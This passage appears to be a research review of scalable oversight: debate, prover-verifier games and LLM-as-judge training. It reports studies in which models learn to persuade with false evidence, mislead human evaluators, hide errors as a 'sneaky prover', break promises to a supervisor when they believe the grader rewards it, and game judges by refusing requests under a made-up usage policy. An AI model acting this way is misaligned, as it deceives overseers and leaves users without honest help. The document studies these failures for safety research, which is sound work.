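Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its mind had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals were also associated with larger changes. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, as the sceptics' argument predicts.

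The researchers also trained a prosecutor to recognise made-up claims almost perfectly, but it still used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies. Penalising each such strategy reduced their number by 57%, but the shift in the juror's belief then grew by only 27% during training, compared with about three quarters when the researchers rewarded persuasion alone. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortions of fact.

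Experiments with people show a similar trade-off. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conditions, a second model predicted how much each of at least twelve possible replies would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change. For open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. Of the eight strategies the researchers put in prompts, offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective.

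Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Where training or prompting made the models more persuasive, it also tended to make their claims less accurate. This shows that selecting for persuasion can favour arguments full of factual claims, some of them false. The study can't show whether people's judgment got worse, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong.

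A supporter of debate would say that these experiments lacked an opponent who could point out the made-up evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that their judge's reliability fell steadily when a model trained without a critic but stayed stable when it trained with one. Sceptics answer that the critic's reward also comes from the judge, so the critic can learn to make spurious attacks on correct answers. Such attacks would lower h in the illustration.

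### Misleading human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether more ordinary training has the same effect on people. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgment, trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, a rule meant to imitate how people check code.

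Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
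| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The model made up evidence for wrong answers both before and after training, but afterwards the evidence was more believable and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

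Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since challenged these results in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so these models could only reward an answer for sounding right. The model being trained received a passage cut to about a tenth of its usual length, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained.

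Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

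Wen's team replied in an earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* (2025). They said many companies shorten texts during training, and that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They stood by their claim that the model had learned to mislead unintentionally.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training misleads people by default, but it doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. It also suggests that the sceptics are most likely to be right when the model can't find the correct answer and the judge can't recognise it, because the model can then increase its reward only by sounding more convincing. With the full passage, the model could increase its reward by being correct, and it did.

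### Errors that several judges accept

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured separately how often a judge accepted correct answers and how often it accepted incorrect ones. A Qwen3-4B model answered school maths problems with its reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. The same model then judged the answers, and training made it more likely to give the accepted answers than the rejected ones. Zhou checked the answers against a key that neither the judge nor the training used.

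After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. In the run Zhou describes in most detail, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, while its acceptance of correct answers stayed at about 96%. On the scale used in the illustration, wrong answers gained about 1.6 in strength and correct ones almost nothing. That is worse than the equal gains sceptics predict, but the acceptance rate for correct answers had little room to rise.

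Zhou also shows how large the problem can get. Let a be the model's answer accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am

which can't exceed 1 − a. A model that is usually right leaves little to exploit. With reasoning switched on, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was 9 percentage points, compared with 74 points with reasoning off. Nor does the gap always grow. When Zhou repeated the reasoning-off experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

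The wrong answers also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a larger Qwen judge accepted 77%, up from 57%. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Training against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

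A stronger judge may not expose the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests that have no single correct response. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, trained other models against those judges, and then had the large model grade the results. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, their scores climbed towards the maximum while the large model's fell, so the large model's grades exposed the reward hacking.

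When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large model gave higher scores too. But one of the highest-scoring models, a Llama model, had learned to refuse requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, and praise its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them did this. They rewrote the large model's instructions to guard against the trick, but it still gave high scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's responses to the baseline's about 90% of the time.

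A person would probably notice at once that these outputs don't answer the request, so they are not persuasive in the ordinary sense. The study is mainly a warning about evaluation, because researchers who relied on the stronger judge's scores would have reported a large improvement.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou found a simple remedy for the maths problems, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though the model's answer was still visible. It had accepted 71.9% when it was just told to work out the answer itself and reject anything doubtful. Apparently, the visible answer had been influencing the judge's own calculation.

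The remedy works because a judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own can accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If s is the judge's accuracy on those problems, its false acceptance rate can't exceed 1 − s. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. Zhou also trained a model using rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented reward hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

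Sceptics can point out that a judge this able hardly needs to hear an argument. If it could solve only 20% of the problems, the upper limit on its false acceptance rate would be 80%, which offers little protection. The actual rate might be much lower, since two models can make different mistakes, but the judge would also reject about 80% of correct answers because it could not reach them itself. Correct answers would therefore seldom earn a reward.

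Zhou's programming experiment supports this objection. For each problem, a judge picked the program it rated highest out of sixteen, and Zhou measured the gap between the judge's approval of its picks and the share that passed the real tests. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. The same step increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

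Like an answer-matching checker, the remedy needs answers that a program can compare. For problems the judge can't solve, supporters have to show instead that a weak judge can recognise a correct step it could not have found. Zhou's results don't rule this out, and Zhou notes that they concern a judge assessing answers without an opponent, not debate. Sceptics argue that a judge's success on problems it can solve is not evidence that it can recognise such steps.

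### Labels in the reward

Supporters of prover-verifier games can also reply that none of these experiments made the reward for persuasion depend on a correctness label, whereas their method does. Labels do seem to make a difference. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key in the same set-up, the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. These results suggest that the judge's errors caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

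But a prover that learns to present correct solutions convincingly may use the same skills on new problems, including those it gets wrong. In the illustration, suppose training on correct answers adds 2 to h. The comparing judge's accuracy rises to 88% if half of that gain carries over to wrong answers, but stays at 73% if all of it does. Training a verifier against a sneaky prover is meant to prevent this, but how well it works depends on how well the verifier's resistance also carries over to new problems.

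Sceptics also worry that a model rewarded for answers labelled correct might learn to give whatever answers its grader rewards, instead of learning to be correct. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader is right. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If the copies behave differently in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model is following the grader.

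They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

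The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over fourteen evaluations, the late version followed the grader more than the early one. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. To check the method, the researchers tested a model that others had trained to cheat for reward. On one coding preference, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

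None of these tasks measured persuasion, so they support the sceptics only indirectly. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader may not need to practise fooling each new judge. Once it believes that a judge likes citations, it has a reason to supply them, real or not. But the same tendency could favour honesty. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so such a model might argue truthfully before a judge it expected to catch its errors.

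## Does prover-verifier training make answers easier for people to check?

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. They paid people to judge solutions from three versions of a model: the original, one trained only to get answers right, and one trained against a small verifier. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with human judges since.

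### The human study

Seventy-five contractors took part. For each test problem, the researchers took 128 solutions from a model and picked at most one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. They left out problems that the model always solved or always failed, about a third of the total. Each contractor saw an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have been right half the time.

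The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and were not told whether their judgments were correct. Each worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

In one sample task, the contractor checks a solution for the total weight of five animals and their container. The solution includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad", but correctly adds the weights to get 260 pounds. The instructions were to forgive odd wording and focus on the maths.

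The scoring may have a weakness. The researchers asked contractors to judge the whole argument, but seem to have classified solutions as correct or incorrect by their final answers alone. If so, a contractor who rejected a garbled argument with the right final answer would have been marked wrong.

### Training for correctness alone

The model trained only for correctness became much better at the problems, but it began solving each question in several ways within one solution, and its text became largely unintelligible. Contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were right or wrong, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions taken after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. According to OpenAI's announcement, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not reliably solve,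 where a reader's check is most useful.

Later studies have found a similar effect, though they used language models as readers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school maths, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. Other models then read part of each solution, without seeing the question, and guessed what answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the solutions from correctness training were harder to follow than those from imitation, even among versions with similar accuracy, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

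Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two models had to discover new ways of working. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models. OpenAI's starting model was also fairly good at school maths, but its answers still became unreadable.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone lowered an automated legibility score by 2.1 points, from an average of about 93. Training a model to write reasoning that other models could follow kept the score at 94.1. The 2.1-point drop is much smaller than the loss OpenAI's contractors experienced, so how far legibility falls seems to depend on the model, the task and the length of training.

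Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared twelve finished reasoning models. They gave weaker models the opening part of a correct solution and recorded how often they could complete it. The more accurate reasoning models tended to help the weaker models less (rank correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so an accurate model can still be easy for weaker models to follow.

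They also asked weak models to judge whether solutions were correct. On competition maths, solutions that were easier to continue were generally easier to judge too. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because the weak models lacked the facts they needed. The twelve models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that correctness training caused the differences.

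### Training against a verifier

Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's.

Kirchner and colleagues mostly present their results as plots, but other accounts give approximate figures. Kim and Lee put answer accuracy at 60% after prover-verifier training and 80% after correctness training. OpenAI says prover-verifier training improved accuracy half as much as correctness training did, which would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

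| Model | Answer accuracy | Contractors' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | Reliable |
| Trained for correctness only | About 80% | Slower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained against a verifier | About 60% | About as reliable as for the starting model |

Prover-verifier training made answers easier to check than correctness training did, and easier than in its own early rounds, but no easier than the starting model's answers. Compared with the starting model, it raised the share of correct answers without reducing readers' ability to judge them.

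The results for contractors are also averages over correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose a contractor at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of incorrect ones, and later accepts 95% and rejects 70%. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%, even though the contractor now accepts 30% of incorrect solutions instead of 20%. A higher average can't rule out that the helpful prover's mistakes became more convincing, as sceptics would expect, only that any such effect outweighed the gain on correct solutions.

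The verifier also improved. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find errors that fooled it. This slowdown might have had a cause unrelated to the verifier, because the helpful and sneaky provers shared weights. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also attacked the verifiers with separate models trained only to deceive. They trained these attackers on the signed reward, the gated reward or convincingness alone.

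Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, and larger verifiers were harder to fool than smaller ones. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test.

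Each verifier also had to pick the best solution from a set in which exactly half were correct. Later verifiers picked a correct one more often. Because half the solutions were always correct, this gain did not come simply from the prover being right more often.

### Subtler errors

The sneaky prover, which is trained to write convincing wrong solutions, also improved. One of its early solutions, to a problem about selling lemonade, rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. Its later solutions look like ordinary homework with one mistake.

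OpenAI's announcement includes two attempts by the sneaky prover at a word problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9, then gives 5 times 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15, and then correctly calculates 5 times 15 as 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would find no error in the round 3 answer.

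Another round-3 solution calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. The correct quotient is 2.875, so the job takes three gallons. The sneaky prover writes 3.25 and rounds up to four. Rounding up is correct here, which helps hide the division error.

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of these solutions. The average rating for incorrect solutions rose over the training rounds, but the lowest rating within each one stayed very low. So the errors became confined to a small part of an otherwise sound argument, though GPT-4 could still find them.

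People also seemed to find the later errors harder to catch. They judged sneaky solutions fairly well overall, but their accuracy fell from round to round. This result comes from a smaller pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have made people better at the later rounds, in which case the true decline was larger. Fatigue could have produced the decline by itself. The GPT-4 ratings don't have this problem and show a similar trend, but they don't measure how well people catch errors.

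### Is the deceiver only a training tool?

If the pilot result holds, the training had the two-sided effect that sceptics describe. It produced one model that argues more clearly for correct answers and another that argues more deceptively for incorrect ones. People might find a mixture of solutions from both provers no easier to judge than solutions from before the training.

Defenders can reply that users would never see such a mixture, because a developer would deploy only the helpful prover. The sneaky one is there to help train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest using the sneaky prover's output to train models that criticise other models' work.

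In the experiment, the same model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and one added paragraph of instructions, headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED", switched it to the sneaky role. Anyone who deployed the helpful prover would be deploying a model that had practised deceiving a verifier, and would be relying on the instructions to keep it from using that skill.

This seems fixable. Only solutions pass from one round to the next, so a developer could train a new prover for the helpful role alone once the last verifier was ready. Using separate models for the roles throughout might be riskier, because their styles could drift apart more easily and let the verifier judge solutions by style instead of correctness.

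Even a separate helpful prover would make mistakes, and it would have learned what verifiers find convincing. The main study is therefore the most relevant evidence for users, because people in it judged the helpful prover's own correct and incorrect solutions. Their average accuracy rose over the rounds of training, which supports the defence, though an average can hide solutions that became harder to judge.

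### The size of the verifier

Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Solutions were hard to read when the verifier was much smaller than this or as large as the prover. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. In one solution from that run, to the question about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "some useful concepts", then concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". The human results for the verifier as large as the prover come from the flawed pilot.

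A weak verifier can gain from a prover, at least on a task with a simple method of checking. Hammond and Adam-Day trained small networks to decide whether two graphs, each a set of about ten points joined by lines, had the same structure. The prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but could learn how to question the prover. Verifiers that were too small did not learn the task even with help. Verifiers also did not improve when they received a single message without asking anything, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game.

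Answers don't necessarily become easier for people to check when the verifier becomes harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for being convincing, the verifiers generally became harder to fool, but human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This fits the view that the reward must also depend on correctness. But this result also comes from the pilot, which had ten contractors and could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

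The human results all come from one set of easy problems, and the 45-second time limit suits a school problem better than a long proof or program. Some of the answers to the synthetic training problems may be wrong, although verifiers trained on real and synthetic problems performed similarly. The experiment shows that training against a small model can help people check simple maths under time pressure. Whether it helps experts with work they can't easily check remains untested.

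### The legibility tax

The gap between 60% and 80% is the legibility tax. As an invented example of why it matters, suppose readers misjudge 20% of solutions from the prover-verifier model and 40% of those from the correctness-only model, with the same rates for right and wrong solutions.

| Out of 100 answers | Trained against a verifier | Trained for correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 80 |
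| Correct and accepted | 48 | 48 |
| Incorrect and accepted | 8 | 8 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 14% |

The two models are equally reliable for someone who uses only the accepted answers, but the correctness-only model is better for someone who uses every answer. If readers were more accurate, misjudging 10% and 20%, the correctness-only model would be slightly better for both uses. If they misjudged 30% and 60%, the prover-verifier model would give more reliable accepted answers. Legibility can have other benefits, such as letting a reader find and repair an error, but a loss of accuracy this large can cancel much of its value.

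Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. Their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to be clear may have limited its reasoning. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable argument. The comparison with a model trained only for correctness also depends on when training stops. An earlier version of that model would have been less accurate but more legible, and the researchers knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

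Sullivan and Koller argue that keeping a model's output readable unavoidably sacrifices some accuracy. They use a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions to track how far the output has drifted from what people would write. They prove that loosening any limit on this drift allows a higher expected reward. If the proof applied to readability, a developer could never reach the highest accuracy without making the text less like human writing.

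Sullivan and Koller's theorem does not show that more accurate models must become harder to understand, because its measure of drift from human behaviour covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes get a problem wrong, so a model that is always right counts as having drifted even if it explains itself perfectly. As the model's probability of giving a wrong answer approaches zero, the measured drift grows without limit. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems most people get wrong, a correct answer after the usual human reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. This gives reason to expect new forms of reasoning on very hard problems, but new reasoning can still be clear. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

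### A separate translator

Kim and Lee put the two-model suggestion into practice with a translator that rewrites the work of a fixed solver trained only for correctness. The translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier sees translations from both roles and learns to predict which have correct answers. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound for its translations. Like the theorem for the original game, this result assumes ideal players.

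For the experiment, they used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They measured accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems:

| Model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, since a translator that copies the answer can't lose accuracy. Kim and Lee ran no human study to test whether the translations are easier for people to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

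The 22.3% figure for ordinary training is also an uncertain basis for comparison. Kim and Lee's reproduction used different models and a different training algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and ended at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They add that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the tax. If so, private reasoning might help the ordinary method without a separate translator.

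One of their examples shows how a translation can become shorter without becoming easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that today's number is 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also works out 126 and gives that as its answer. The two solutions contain the same steps, and the wrong answer follows from them more directly than the right one. A verifier that can add 42 to 126 itself may not need the missing step, but a struggling reader would.

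Faithfulness also creates a problem when the solver is wrong, because the translator must then present an error clearly. Kim and Lee's reward includes a penalty that seems designed to discourage the translator from making errors too convincing. The translator writes four versions, and each one's score depends on how convincing the verifier finds it compared with the other three. If the solver's answer is wrong, a version that keeps the answer and is less convincing than average earns −2. A more convincing version loses points in proportion to its lead over the average, but with four versions that loss can't exceed about 1.7. Even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer therefore earns more than an unconvincing one, so safety depends on the verifier catching the error, as in the original game.

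The arrangement has one clear advantage over a single prover. The solver, which chooses the answers, is never trained to deceive, and the model that is has little influence over the answers.

Some evidence from people suggests that rewriting a model's reasoning makes it easier to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups of people rated raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of it, and explanations written afterwards. They rated the summaries and explanations as more comprehensible than the raw text. But these ratings don't measure whether people can catch mistakes, and participants might rate a fluent summary of a wrong argument just as highly. A test of whether translation helps people check answers would give contractors the translator's correct and incorrect solutions and count how many of each they accept.

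## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Several groups have tested debate by keeping the judge fixed, making the debaters better at winning, and measuring how often the judge picks the right answer. The researchers assign the sides, so a judge who guesses is right half the time, and accuracy rises only if the improvement helps the true side more than the false side. When the questions are about a story that only the debaters can read, stronger debaters have usually made judges more accurate, and in one experiment training the debaters raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. On other kinds of questions, the effect is small or absent.

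### Questions about a hidden story

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Researchers usually keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debate. In most versions, the debaters can quote the story, and a program marks each quote as verified if it matches the text exactly. Researchers tell the judge to trust only verified quotes.

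This creates a knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge even if they are all copies of one model. Researchers can also measure the judge's accuracy with no help and after reading the story, and use both as reference points. The drawback is that the judge has a source of truth that debaters can't fake, though they can still quote it selectively.

To measure persuasiveness, researchers run tournaments and give each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

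1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates. The ratings depend only on whom the judge picked, which means that a developer can raise them without knowing any correct answers.

### From human debaters to models

People can debate well in these experiments. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on several of them, describes hiring about half of New York University's debate team. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

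The first attempt to train models to debate was less successful. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning on versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer. Later versions beat earlier ones, and a reading of about thirty debates suggested that they had learned to find better evidence.

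But judge accuracy showed no strong relationship with the debaters' ratings. Accuracy did rise when Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on correct answers, but that gain came from improving the judge rather than the debaters. Averaged over debaters of all strengths, accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that received the same training but never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had learned to use the debates, not just to guess from the questions.

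In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made debaters more persuasive without training them. For each speech, a model wrote up to 32 versions, and a second model, which had not read the story, chose the most persuasive. In some cases the debater also revised its speech after criticism. The researchers applied these methods to four language models to create twenty debaters of different strengths. They rated the debaters on one set of questions and measured judge accuracy on another, with each debater facing a copy of itself.

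Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, and this held for three different judges. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Ratings were higher for defending correct answers, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive. In contrast, judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

The table gives accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as debater or consultant, choosing the best of 16 versions of each speech.

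| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

In a separate experiment, people were less accurate when they judged either of two lower-rated debaters. That suggests the trend extends to human judges, but the questions were different. Accuracy was also similar for those two debaters even though their ratings differed by 139 points, so people and models are probably persuaded by different things.

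There are reasons to be careful with these results. Choosing the best of 16 speeches exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than thousands of training updates would. The models had also received training that encourages honesty. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when defending the wrong answer, and reduced this by rewording the instructions and using the most tempting wrong answers. Some of the correct side's advantage may still come from a reluctance to lie, which a model trained to win could lose. Michael also argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the consultancy comparison was too easy to beat, because the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

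### When the judge lacks skill instead of information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these findings hold outside reading comprehension. This study preceded the one in which Kenton and others trained a proposer and critic. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had a text hidden from the judge, while in the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

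Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but results were mixed against the harder baseline of a judge answering alone. When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When there was no hidden text, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 no significant advantage. The researchers consider these two judges the most informative because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them.

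Kenton and colleagues then compared five debaters, ranging from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four speeches. All five did better when defending the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, though less than Khan and colleagues had found. On the text-only tasks where the judge had all the information, the ratings were close together and accuracy hardly changed. Choosing the best of four speeches made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate, which Kenton and colleagues call a mildly negative sign for training.

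One explanation is that a judge who can't read the story has to rely on the debaters, so their skill matters more than it does to a judge who can see the whole maths problem and already has an opinion. Experiments that hide the text from the judge may therefore overstate how much debate helps when the judge's weakness is reasoning rather than missing information.

### Training debaters against a calibrated judge

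In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael returned to the hidden stories. They trained the debaters, as Radhakrishnan had, but first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, because it was too easily persuaded. Before fine-tuning, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Fine-tuning it on the verdicts and confidence ratings that people had given in earlier debates and consultancies made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to how often it was right. The judge never trained on the new debaters' speeches.

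The debater was a version of Llama-3 8B that could read long texts. It first learned to imitate speeches by human debaters and GPT-4 models. Then it practised against itself in debates with two speeches per side. The researchers collected training data as follows:

1. One debater writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one.
2. The debate splits into two versions, one for each opening. In each version, the debater again writes two alternatives for its second speech.
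3. The judge reads the four resulting debates and states its confidence in the debater's answer.
4. A second speech gets the judge's confidence at the end of its debate as its score. An opening speech gets the average over the two debates that contain it.

Each debate yields three pairs of speeches that defend the same answer from the same starting point. The usual way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better speech more likely and the worse one less likely. Standard DPO uses only the ranking, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the two scores, C₀ and C₁, into a target probability that the first speech is better:

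P = σ(7(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The target is 0.80 if the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.99 if they are 0.9 and 0.3. Standard DPO would use a target of 1 in both cases.

For each speech, let g be the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing it and the starting model's. With g₀ for the first speech and g₁ for the second, the trained model's implied preference for the first is σ(0.5(g₀ − g₁)), and training brings this number close to P. Models trained with graded targets beat those trained with standard DPO. The researchers ran two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The debaters' reward did not use the correct answers.

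They used 433 new questions to test versions of the debater saved at different points in training. The debater's win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy, measured with each version debating itself, rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 questions. The trend was statistically significant both on questions that were easy for the model and on those that were hard for it.

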